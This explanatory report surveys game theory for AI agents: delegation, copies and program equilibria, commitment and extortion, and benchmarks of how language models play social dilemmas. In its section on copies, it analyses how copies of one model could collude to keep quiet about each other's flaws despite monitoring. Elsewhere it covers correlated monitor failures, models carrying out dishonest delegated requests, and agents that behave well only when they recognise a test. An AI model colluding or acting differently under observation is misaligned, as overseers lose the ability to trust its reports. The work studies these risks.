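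In the advertising example, launching the first campaign alongside the second adds 0.4 times the difference between their values. The first agent expects this to add about 0.38. Sharing the budget also makes the amount less uncertain, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so the agent acts because the expected amount is above the limit.

Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values. The advertising example is sensitive to small changes in its numbers, because the expected value of 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5 and the first agent gains only 0.02 by defecting. The agents also disagree despite knowing each other's estimates, whereas Fearon's argument about wars suggests that fully rational agents with the same information would agree. Exchanging evidence might therefore remove their reason to act first, though the model doesn't cover this.

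An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with two principals. Two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables, and each can respond at once or wait for its government. Both countries get 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. These payoffs form a Stag Hunt, in which waiting is better for a system that thinks the probability of the other waiting is above one third. Two systems that each expect the other to act would both act, even though each would wait if the other were switched off.

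An attacker makes the problem even harder. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) model a defending agent that can always ask a person for supervision while another agent attacks. They derive what the defender must believe about the game and the person's rationality before it will ask.

### Do people treat machines like other players?

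In a standard game, only the payoffs and the partner's strategy matter, not whether the partner is a person or a machine. Karpus and colleagues (2021) tested this in nine experiments where people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with a person or an AI system. People expected the AI system to be as cooperative as a human partner, but they cooperated with it less. They also felt less guilt about exploiting it, according to the review of this research in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026).

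Distrust therefore can't explain the difference. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, someone who cared only about money would defect against any partner. The extra cooperation with human partners must come from something the money payoffs leave out, such as guilt or concern for the other player. To predict what people will do, an analyst may need a different payoff table for each kind of partner.

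Exploiting a machine can still hurt a person. A driver who cuts in front of a driverless taxi, knowing that it always brakes, delays the passenger. Companies may respond by making their agents less accommodating, which could leave considerate drivers worse off too.

Knowing that a partner is a machine can also affect repeated interactions. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a program, and misled some of them about which it was. Programs that passed as human elicited more cooperation than real people did, but lost this advantage when players knew they were facing a program. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine may therefore reduce cooperation.

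Conversation seems to help people and programs cooperate. Crandall and colleagues (2018) let a program send its human partner messages the researchers had written in advance. According to Anwar and Georgalos, this roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, raising it to the level seen between two people.

### People playing with a current language model

Anwar and Georgalos ran their own experiment between March and June 2026, with 234 people at two British universities. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Most participants played with GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI chatbot. The chatbot started each of the seven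 games with no memory of the earlier ones.

| Partner | Chat | People | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 72 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 69% |

The people chose to cooperate with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat per game and 85% with a chat before every round. GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the first round, whether or not it could chat, so most of the difference came from the people.

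The theory of repeated games doesn't predict this increase. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation when the discount factor is at least (37 − 30)/(37 − 17), or 0.35, and here it was 0.8. Chat doesn't change this threshold, but it can change what people expect of each other.

Without chat, about 40% of the people played as if they had decided always to defect. This cost them money because GPT-5.2 behaved much like tit-for-tat, the program that won Axelrod's tournament by copying its partner's last move. A game lasted five rounds on average, so someone who always cooperated with such a player could expect 5 × 30 = 150 points, while someone who always defected could expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The difference was worth £3.60 if that game was chosen for payment. Those people may have learned from experience, since mutual cooperation without chat rose from 34% in the first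 three games to 52% in the last three.

With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. Anwar and Georgalos therefore find no sign of the reluctance that earlier studies reported, at least when the players can talk. But they ran the games without chat and the games between people in Birmingham, and the other two conditions in Lancaster, so comparing chat with no chat, or machine with human partners, also means comparing two groups of students. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but they might explain a gap of 8. The experiment also can't show whether people are reluctant to cooperate with GPT-5.2 when they can't talk, because no condition had two people play without chat.

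People seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With another person, 40% played tit-for-tat and 15% cooperated whatever happened. With GPT-5.2, nobody played tit-for-tat and 40% cooperated whatever happened. These estimates are uncertain because a player who always cooperates and one who would retaliate behave the same way until their partner defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. If the difference is real, a less cooperative model could take advantage of people who were used to one like GPT-5.2.

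The participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than the people did. A game-theoretic model that assumes both players use grim trigger, which means never cooperating again after a defection, would therefore fit the people less well than it fits GPT-5.2.

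### Delegating dishonesty

The delegation games described earlier assume that a person's preferences are fixed and model how well an AI agent serves them. But the way people delegate can change how they choose. Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In one task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

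About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they had to give a program explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were. When they only had to set a goal for the program, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16% were honest, and those who chose profit never had to tell it to lie. In other experiments, where people wrote instructions for language models or human agents, the language models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest requests.

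This is a problem for assistance games, in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. A machine that watched someone report their own die rolls would conclude that they valued honesty. If it saw only the goal they set, it might conclude that they valued money more. Assistance games assume that one fixed set of payoffs lies behind all of a person's choices, but these results suggest that the choices also depend on how directly the person has to lie.

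The off switch doesn't help here either, because the person doesn't want to press it. The machine and its user both get good payoffs in the model, but the people harmed by the false reports aren't players in it.

Delegation also affects negotiations. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a study by Misra (2025) in which people instructed language models to negotiate for them. People's personalities influenced their instructions, which in turn affected how the agents behaved. The agents often settled on fair splits, as people do, but their results varied more than people's.

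Delegation can also make good intentions easier to prove. The same paper describes a study by Erlei (2025) of markets in which customers rely on an expert, such as a car mechanic, to tell them what they need. Experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish ones by letting a language model make the expert's decisions, as long as customers could see the goal it followed. When customers couldn't see the goal, they trusted the language models less than human experts.

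## What can AI players do that human players cannot?

Customers who can see the goal an expert's language model follows know more about that goal than they could know about a human expert's motives. Software differs from people in other ways that standard game theory rarely had to consider. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, one program can read another's code before dealing with it, and a programmer can build in a promise that the program can't break. These differences can help players cooperate, but they can also help them collude or make their conflicts worse.

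### Copies that choose alike

Game theory normally assumes that players choose independently, but copies of one model often make the same choice because they reason in the same way. In an early version of the experiment in which groups of agents built a fantasy game, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

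Two copies of a language model are more likely than two people to give the same answer, which helps when players need to match. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. When players were rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When players were rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

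To make different choices without talking, players need either different habits or a way to choose at random. Two players who each picked a letter at random would match once in 26 tries on average. The models did better when the researchers told them to list many answers and choose one at random. Pairs of different models also matched less often than pairs of copies. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect.

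Ballestero and colleagues use a hiring example to show how AI agents can do worse when they rely on the same information. Two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. The share of highly productive people among each firm's new staff is 73% if the agents read different kinds of document, but falls to 69% if they read the same kind, because they then make the same mistakes.

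The flooded job queue described earlier is a more extreme case. Constant requests help an agent only if the others don't send them, but all the agents sent them, and in one run the system accepted about one request in 20,000. Many requests were presumably repeats, so this figure measures congestion, not the share of jobs that failed.

Identical agents can still divide up work if they can talk to each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents specialised in different types of flaw, and the group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws.

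Copies also tend to fail on the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both ran on the same small Mistral model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. With that much overlap, about 9.5% of problems would get past both monitors in the earlier example, which each miss 10%. Using a different model for one of the agents reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing that model from another company did not reduce it significantly further.

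### Should copies cooperate with each other?

Suppose the two platforms' agents are copies of one model and choose only once whether to restrict or loosen. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. An agent that restricts can expect 3*p*, and one that loosens can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Restricting is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what the other will do, an approach called evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. The agents choose separately, so neither can affect the other's choice, and loosening adds 2 points if the other restricts and 1 if it loosens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning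 that it is a sign the twin will cooperate too but doesn't cause the twin to do so.

The philosopher David Lewis connected this dispute to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argues that a fellow prisoner who thinks the same way plays the same role as the predictor. With these sums, evidential reasoning favours leaving the $1,000 if the prediction is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the players needn't be close copies. Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however alike the players were, because his choice doesn't affect whether the million is there.

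Defenders of cooperation point out that twins who reason evidentially get 3 each, while twins who reason causally get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that such situations reward irrational choices. But they can accept that, before such a situation arises, it would be rational to become someone who cooperates, if others will respond to that. An AI developer can prepare copies in this way because training affects the behaviour of every copy. So even by causal reasoning, a developer who wants two copies to get 3 each should train them to cooperate with each other. The two sides still disagree about what a copy that is already deployed should choose.

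It is also easy to overestimate *p*. If two copies have loosened in every past game, their choices have matched 100% of the time, but that record doesn't show what one would do if the other restricted.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, then had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, then less often as the figure rose further.

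The payoffs in this test were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the calculation above gives a threshold of 75%. That calculation assumes that a partner who doesn't match makes the opposite choice, but the models more often assumed that such a partner would defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. The researchers also raised the value of a partner's cooperation by 3 or 7 points, which would put the threshold above 55% under the first assumption but at 20% or less under the second. Three of the five models in this test cooperated nearly every time once similarity reached 10 to 30%, which fits the second assumption much better.

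A model may also rely on a similarity score regardless of what it measures. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses, so a dishonest partner could exploit them by claiming to be similar.

Agents may also work out for themselves how similar their partner is. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents that plan ahead consistently settled on cooperation in simple social dilemmas. In their explanation, such an agent is unsure what it will decide. If its partner seems to behave similarly, the agent takes its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will cooperate too.

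Copies could use the same reasoning to collude against the people they work for, without exchanging messages or meeting more than once. In the earlier example of two models that review each other's work, both report flaws if they meet once and choose independently. But if they choose alike with probability *p*, keeping quiet is worth 3*p* and reporting is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), so evidential reasoning favours keeping quiet when *p* is above 2/3.

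### Programs that read each other

A program that can read the other player's code doesn't have to guess how similar they are. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both platforms submit it, each gets 3. If one platform submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the platform that switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recounts, Tennenholtz also proved a folk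 theorem, like the one for repeated games, which shows that many other outcomes can be equilibria too. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Comparing code is a fragile way to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with its own clique, the programs whose code is identical to its own. If one programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, two programs that do the same thing will defect against each other.

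Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the rule.

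A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "the two FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove that conditional from the programs' code, so it can also prove that they cooperate. Both programs then find this proof and cooperate. A practical version has to limit the length of the proofs it searches for, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

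FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when it could have had 5. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The three programs behave as follows:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same rule in different code | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
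|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

Proving what an unfamiliar program will do is usually too hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

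Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 84% of the time even after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

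The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2 write such programs, read their opponent's latest one and revise their own, ten times. Agents told to deceive when it helped did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where the more successful types spread, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both. The programs soon relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on the opponent's past moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which doesn't require readable code.

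Glass replaced code with plain English. In each round, one player read another's written strategy, then either split 60 units equally with that player or kept them all. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the strategies and decided what each would do. All seven strategies that took the other player into account scored higher than the two that didn't, one of which always shared while the other always kept everything. The winner, called Mirror, shared with those that would share with it. As with FairBot, it would be consistent for two Mirrors either to share with each other or not to, but here the language model simply judged that they would share. The ranking also depends on which strategies were in the tournament, and only one of them always kept everything.

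Today's agents can read one another's short programs and written plans. But a language model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and a written plan helps others predict what an agent will do only if the agent follows it.

In practice, agents are more likely to have partial information about each other, such as which company made the other agent or how it answered some test questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases and treats the amount of information as a design choice. If the agents learn nothing about each other, they play the original game. A designer who wants two agents to check each other's work might therefore hide which model each is running on.

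### When one player can simulate another

A program could also find out what another will do by running it. If both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. A 2019 proposal by Oesterheld avoids this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so every program before it does too.

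An opponent that always defects would get a payoff of 5 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates outright and 1 in the rest. Its average of 1.2 is well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Extending this to three players is harder because each program must simulate two others. Each simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

If only one side can simulate the other, that side may be the only one to benefit. Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle for a client who would accept anything above $60, and the buyer has a copy of the agent. The buyer can try different offers on the copy, learn that it rejects $60 but accepts $61, and then offer the real agent $61. A human seller can remember a buyer who keeps testing them, but the buyer can test each offer on a fresh copy of the agent that has no memory of the earlier ones.

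Simulation can also build trust. A client could test a copy of an investment agent many times before giving it money, and an agent that can't tell a test from the real thing has a reason to behave well in both. But if it can tell them apart, the tests may only show how it behaves when tested.

### Committing first

In Chicken, a player can gain by giving up the freedom to choose. Suppose one driverless car visibly locks itself into pressing on. The other car now gets 1 by giving way and 0 by pressing on, so it gives way, and the first car gets 5. This works only if the other car learns of the commitment in time, because a secret commitment carries the same risk of a crash but can't influence the other car's choice.

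Both cars have this incentive, which is where the danger lies. Suppose each can lock itself in before they meet, without knowing whether the other has done the same. A locked-in car gets 5 if the other is still flexible and 0 if it isn't. A flexible car gets 1 against a locked-in one. If both are flexible, assume that they randomise as described earlier, which is worth 5/3 to each. If the other car locks itself in with probability *c*, the two options are worth the same when

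5(1 − *c*) = *c* + (5/3)(1 − *c*),

which gives *c* = 10/13, or about 77%. If both cars lock themselves in with this probability, they crash 62% of the time, compared with 44% when neither can commit. Each car's average payoff falls from about 1.67 to 1.15. There are also equilibria in which only one car locks itself in, but the cars would first have to settle which one.

If a commitment works only when it comes first, players have a reason to make it as early as possible, perhaps before they know much about the other side. AI researchers call this a commitment race. People do this too, but software could do it in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

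Conditional commitments might help. A car could publish the rule "if you follow this rule too, a public coin toss decides who goes first". Two cars with this rule never crash, and each gets an average payoff of (5 + 1)/2 = 3. CliqueBot and FairBot are conditional commitments of the same kind.

It is hard to decide how the rule should treat a car that is locked into pressing on. If cars that follow the rule always give way to it, the locked-in car gets 5, which is more than the 3 it would get by following the rule. If they instead press on with probability *r*, it gets 5(1 − *r*) on average. Removing the advantage of locking in therefore requires *r* to be at least 40%, which means that cars following the rule must crash into locked-in cars at least 40% of the time. Two fair-minded players may also publish different rules, such as a coin toss and "first to arrive goes first", and they then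 face the problem of choosing a convention again.

### Threats and extortion

Commitment also makes extortion easier. Suppose an attacker demands $20 for not destroying data worth $100 to its owner, and destroying the data would cost the attacker $1. If the attacker can't commit, it has no reason to carry out the threat after a refusal, so an owner who knows this won't pay. If it can commit, the owner is better off paying. But the owner might also have committed, in this case to refusing. These are the payoffs, with the attacker's first:

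| | Owner decides case by case | Owner has committed to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes no threat | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Attacker makes a binding threat | $20, −$20 | −$1, −$100 |

If the attacker sees the owner's commitment first, it has no reason to make the threat. If neither side sees the other's commitment, the attacker destroys the data and both lose.

An attacker with many possible victims may not know which of them would pay. Suppose the attacker gains 20 when a victim pays and loses 1 when a victim refuses. If a share *q* would pay, a threat brings in 20*q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is positive when *q* is above 1/21, or about 5%. To deter such attackers, about 95% of victims would have to refuse. People seldom manage this, since each victim is tempted to pay just once. A developer could train every copy of a model to refuse, which would give attackers much less reason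 to try. But an attacker that tests one copy and finds a threat that works can use it against all the others.

To refuse threats, a player also has to recognise them. The bicycle seller who won't go below $60 turns away a buyer who offers $50, but few people would call this extortion. One possible test is whether a player would do the same thing if doing so couldn't influence anyone. The seller would still keep the bicycle, but the attacker would have no reason to spend $1 destroying the data.

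### How binding are today's commitments?

An AI agent's commitment today is usually only as firm as its principal's. A company can program its purchasing agent never to pay more than a certain price, but it can change the program later, and a seller who knows this may wait or complain to the company. A contract can make a promise binding, but it can do that for people too. Agents that Anthropic had told to rewrite the same program settled their dispute with a tournament, and the losers kept to the result, though nothing in the set-up forced them to. Fully binding commitments between AI agents, and the races to make them, are therefore still mostly theoretical.

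If a company can switch off or correct its AI agent, it can also stop the agent from carrying out a threat or keeping a promise. To make the agent's commitments fully credible, the company would have to give up that control, and then it couldn't stop the agent from acting on a commitment that turned out to be a mistake.

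## How do language models behave in these games?

Researchers can test how language models play the simpler games introduced above by describing a situation, offering options and recording what the model chooses. Choices differ greatly between models, and a change of wording can reverse a model's choice.

### A benchmark built from a catalogue of risks

Cobben and colleagues built their benchmark, the source of the two-platform example, from the 604 strategic risks that GPT-5.1 had picked out of a catalogue of 1,612 risks. Matching these to games gave 1,816 risk-game pairs. For each pair, GPT-5.1 wrote a story from each side's point of view, with two options and payoffs for all four outcomes. It then graded the stories from 0 to 10 for realism and for fit with the intended game. The researchers kept the 1,535 scenarios that scored at least 8 on both.

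A program confirmed that the payoffs in 1,530 of the scenarios have the right order for their game. Two members of the team also read 30 of the stories without the payoffs and named the same game as each other for 26 of them. This agreement isn't quite the same as how often they recognised the game GPT-5.1 was writing about.

In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration. Each of 15 models advised both sides separately, without knowing what it had told the other. A scenario counted as a success if the two recommendations together produced the highest sum of payoffs. These are the success rates for all 15 models and for four of them:

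| Game | Scenarios | All 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 98% | 84% | 59% | 2% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 92% | 87% | 91% | 54% |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 70% | 84% | 31% | 20% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 91% | 78% | 81% | 88% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 68% | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
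| All scenarios | 1,535 | 61% | 87% | 81% | 63% | 35% |

(In No Conflict, which serves as a check, one option is best for both players whatever the other does.)

Success in a prisoner's dilemma requires both sides to cooperate, which would happen 25% of the time if each side's choice were decided by a coin toss, so Grok's 2% reflects a consistent tendency to defect. Across all models, both sides cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and both defected in 32%. In most of the rest, the model gave the two sides different advice.

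Selfish advice explains only part of the 39% of scenarios that failed. About two-fifths of the failures came from the Stag Hunt, Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, where the players mainly need to match each other's choices. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two sides can't discuss whose favourite to choose. With the payoffs of 5 and 3 used earlier, two players in the mixed equilibrium would also match only 47% of the time. In about a fifth of Stag Hunts, the models recommended the safe option to both sides, which may be good advice for a client who doubts the other party.

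The score for Chicken depends on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 chose, because the two sides' payoffs often add up to the same total, or nearly so, whether both give way or only one does. When the researchers drew new payoffs in the same order, the models' overall scores fell by 8 points on average, entirely because of Chicken. The models' ranking hardly changed.

### The same game in words and in numbers

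The main test leaves out the payoffs, but Cobben and colleagues also gave 14 of the models the stories with the payoffs included. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium play then rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and choices that maximised the players' total payoff fell by 10.6 points. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models changed most, making 15 to 30 points fewer of these total-maximising choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

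The researchers then removed the story and left only a table of payoffs with options called A and B. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models reached the equilibrium of mutual defection 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had recommended cooperation to both sides in 98% of the stories, but when given only the tables it defected almost every time.

This reversal need not be inconsistent. If the numbers include everything a player cares about, defecting is the right answer in a game played once. A story about drones that kill without human approval also involves people who aren't players, and an adviser might reasonably consider them. But this can't fully explain why some models changed their answers when the researchers added numbers to the story, since those people were still in it. The numbers may have made the task look like a textbook exercise, or made the client's interests clearer.

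Either way, a model that recommends restraint in a story may not do so when it works from a spreadsheet of expected profits.

The order of the options also affects what the models choose. In Coordination scenarios with explicit payoffs, the models matched about 85% of the time, and shuffling the options lowered this by 10.5 percentage points on average. Some of their success therefore came from picking whichever option was listed first. In one scenario about two hospitals choosing a data standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "Alpha" over "Beta" because it came first, both in the alphabet and in the text. This is a focal point of the kind Schelling described, but it fails if the other hospital sees a different list.

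### What one recommendation can show

Since each model advised both sides, the main scores don't show what happens when the two sides use different models. Cobben and colleagues calculated this by combining the models' existing answers. The average success rate fell from 63% to 57%, and the most cooperative models' rates fell the most. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 44 percentage points because its partners often defected. In those cases its client got the worst payoff, so a high score in this benchmark does not mean a model protects its client well.

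Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 5 read 2,666 samples of reasoning from ten of the models and found signs that the model had recognised a test in only 9 (0.34%). The true rate may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and for five of the ten models Claude Sonnet 5 saw only summaries of the reasoning.

GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, judged them and was also one of the models tested. It scored 64%, so it had no obvious advantage, but the scenarios may still reflect its assumptions about what a dilemma looks like. Real ministers can also ask for more information, delay or call the other side. The models only gave advice, so the test doesn't establish what they would do if they could act themselves.

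The results are at least repeatable. The researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, and on average 92% of a model's answers matched its most common outcome for that scenario. They couldn't repeat the test with Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Pro because their developers had withdrawn them. Newer models have since replaced most of the others, and nobody seems to have published scores for the newer models yet.

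### Playing the same partner again

A player can reward or punish its partner only if a game lasts more than one round. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, journal version 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play many two-by-two games for a fixed number of rounds, against one another and against simple strategies modelled on people's. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

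Like grim trigger, GPT-4 also never cooperated again after its partner had defected once. With the platforms' payoffs, a single accidental defection in the second of ten rounds could reduce the payoff in each of the remaining eight rounds from 3 points to 1.

The obvious solution to a repeated Battle of the Sexes is to take turns, which gives each player an average of 4 points per round with the earlier payoffs. If one player takes turns and the other always chooses its favourite, they match only half the time, and the second player averages 2.5. GPT-4 failed to take turns. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later models on this game. By the final rounds, pairs of Claude 3.5 agents coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o did moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

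A much larger comparison comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models and 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds, and the models knew in advance which round would be the last. All 25 did similarly well at coordination and competition. But in the prisoner's dilemma and other social dilemmas, they cooperated in anywhere from 1.5% to 71.5% of rounds. Three models illustrate the range:

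| How often the model cooperated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all rounds | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After its partner cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After its partner defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| In the last round | 56.9% | 0% | under 2.7% |

The scores in the top row depend partly on which partners each model played. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, and played each one once per game. A model that copies its partner will cooperate more in a group with fewer defectors. GPT-5 Nano played other models as well, but it defected whatever its partner did, so its partners can't explain its low score.

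Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the last round is the self-interested choice. With the platforms' payoffs, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 32 points by defecting only in the last round, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. But if a model is known to defect at the end, its partner may stop cooperating sooner, as in the earlier example of platforms that know which month will be the last.

Affonso suggests that Claude's training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, or that the model may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 20-round games. With a partner programmed to be generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. GPT-5.2 had rarely defected first against the British students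 described earlier, but in those games nobody knew which round would be the last.

A company's newer models may not behave like its older ones. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so the drop at OpenAI may be mostly limited to its small models. The results for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash contrast with a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile players, while Google's exploited cooperative ones (recounted in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). A business that upgrades the model behind its negotiating agent should test the new one before relying on it.

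### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Two studies in 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated less than models that answer immediately.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent got 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among those who shared it. If all seven shared one pot, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. Each round, the agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

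Four models without this kind of reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models (OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini) contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People in an earlier experiment with the same basic design averaged 18.3.

o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, giving 9.3 tokens at its low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. It still earned least at the high setting, about 37 tokens per round, which is less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment is a likely reason, since each token spent on it takes 3 from the agent being punished.

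According to *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o, and reasoning models from Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic also cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with a larger share of reasoning models earned less overall. Companies choosing which model to deploy could therefore face a social dilemma, like the two platforms choosing between loyal and public-spirited agents.

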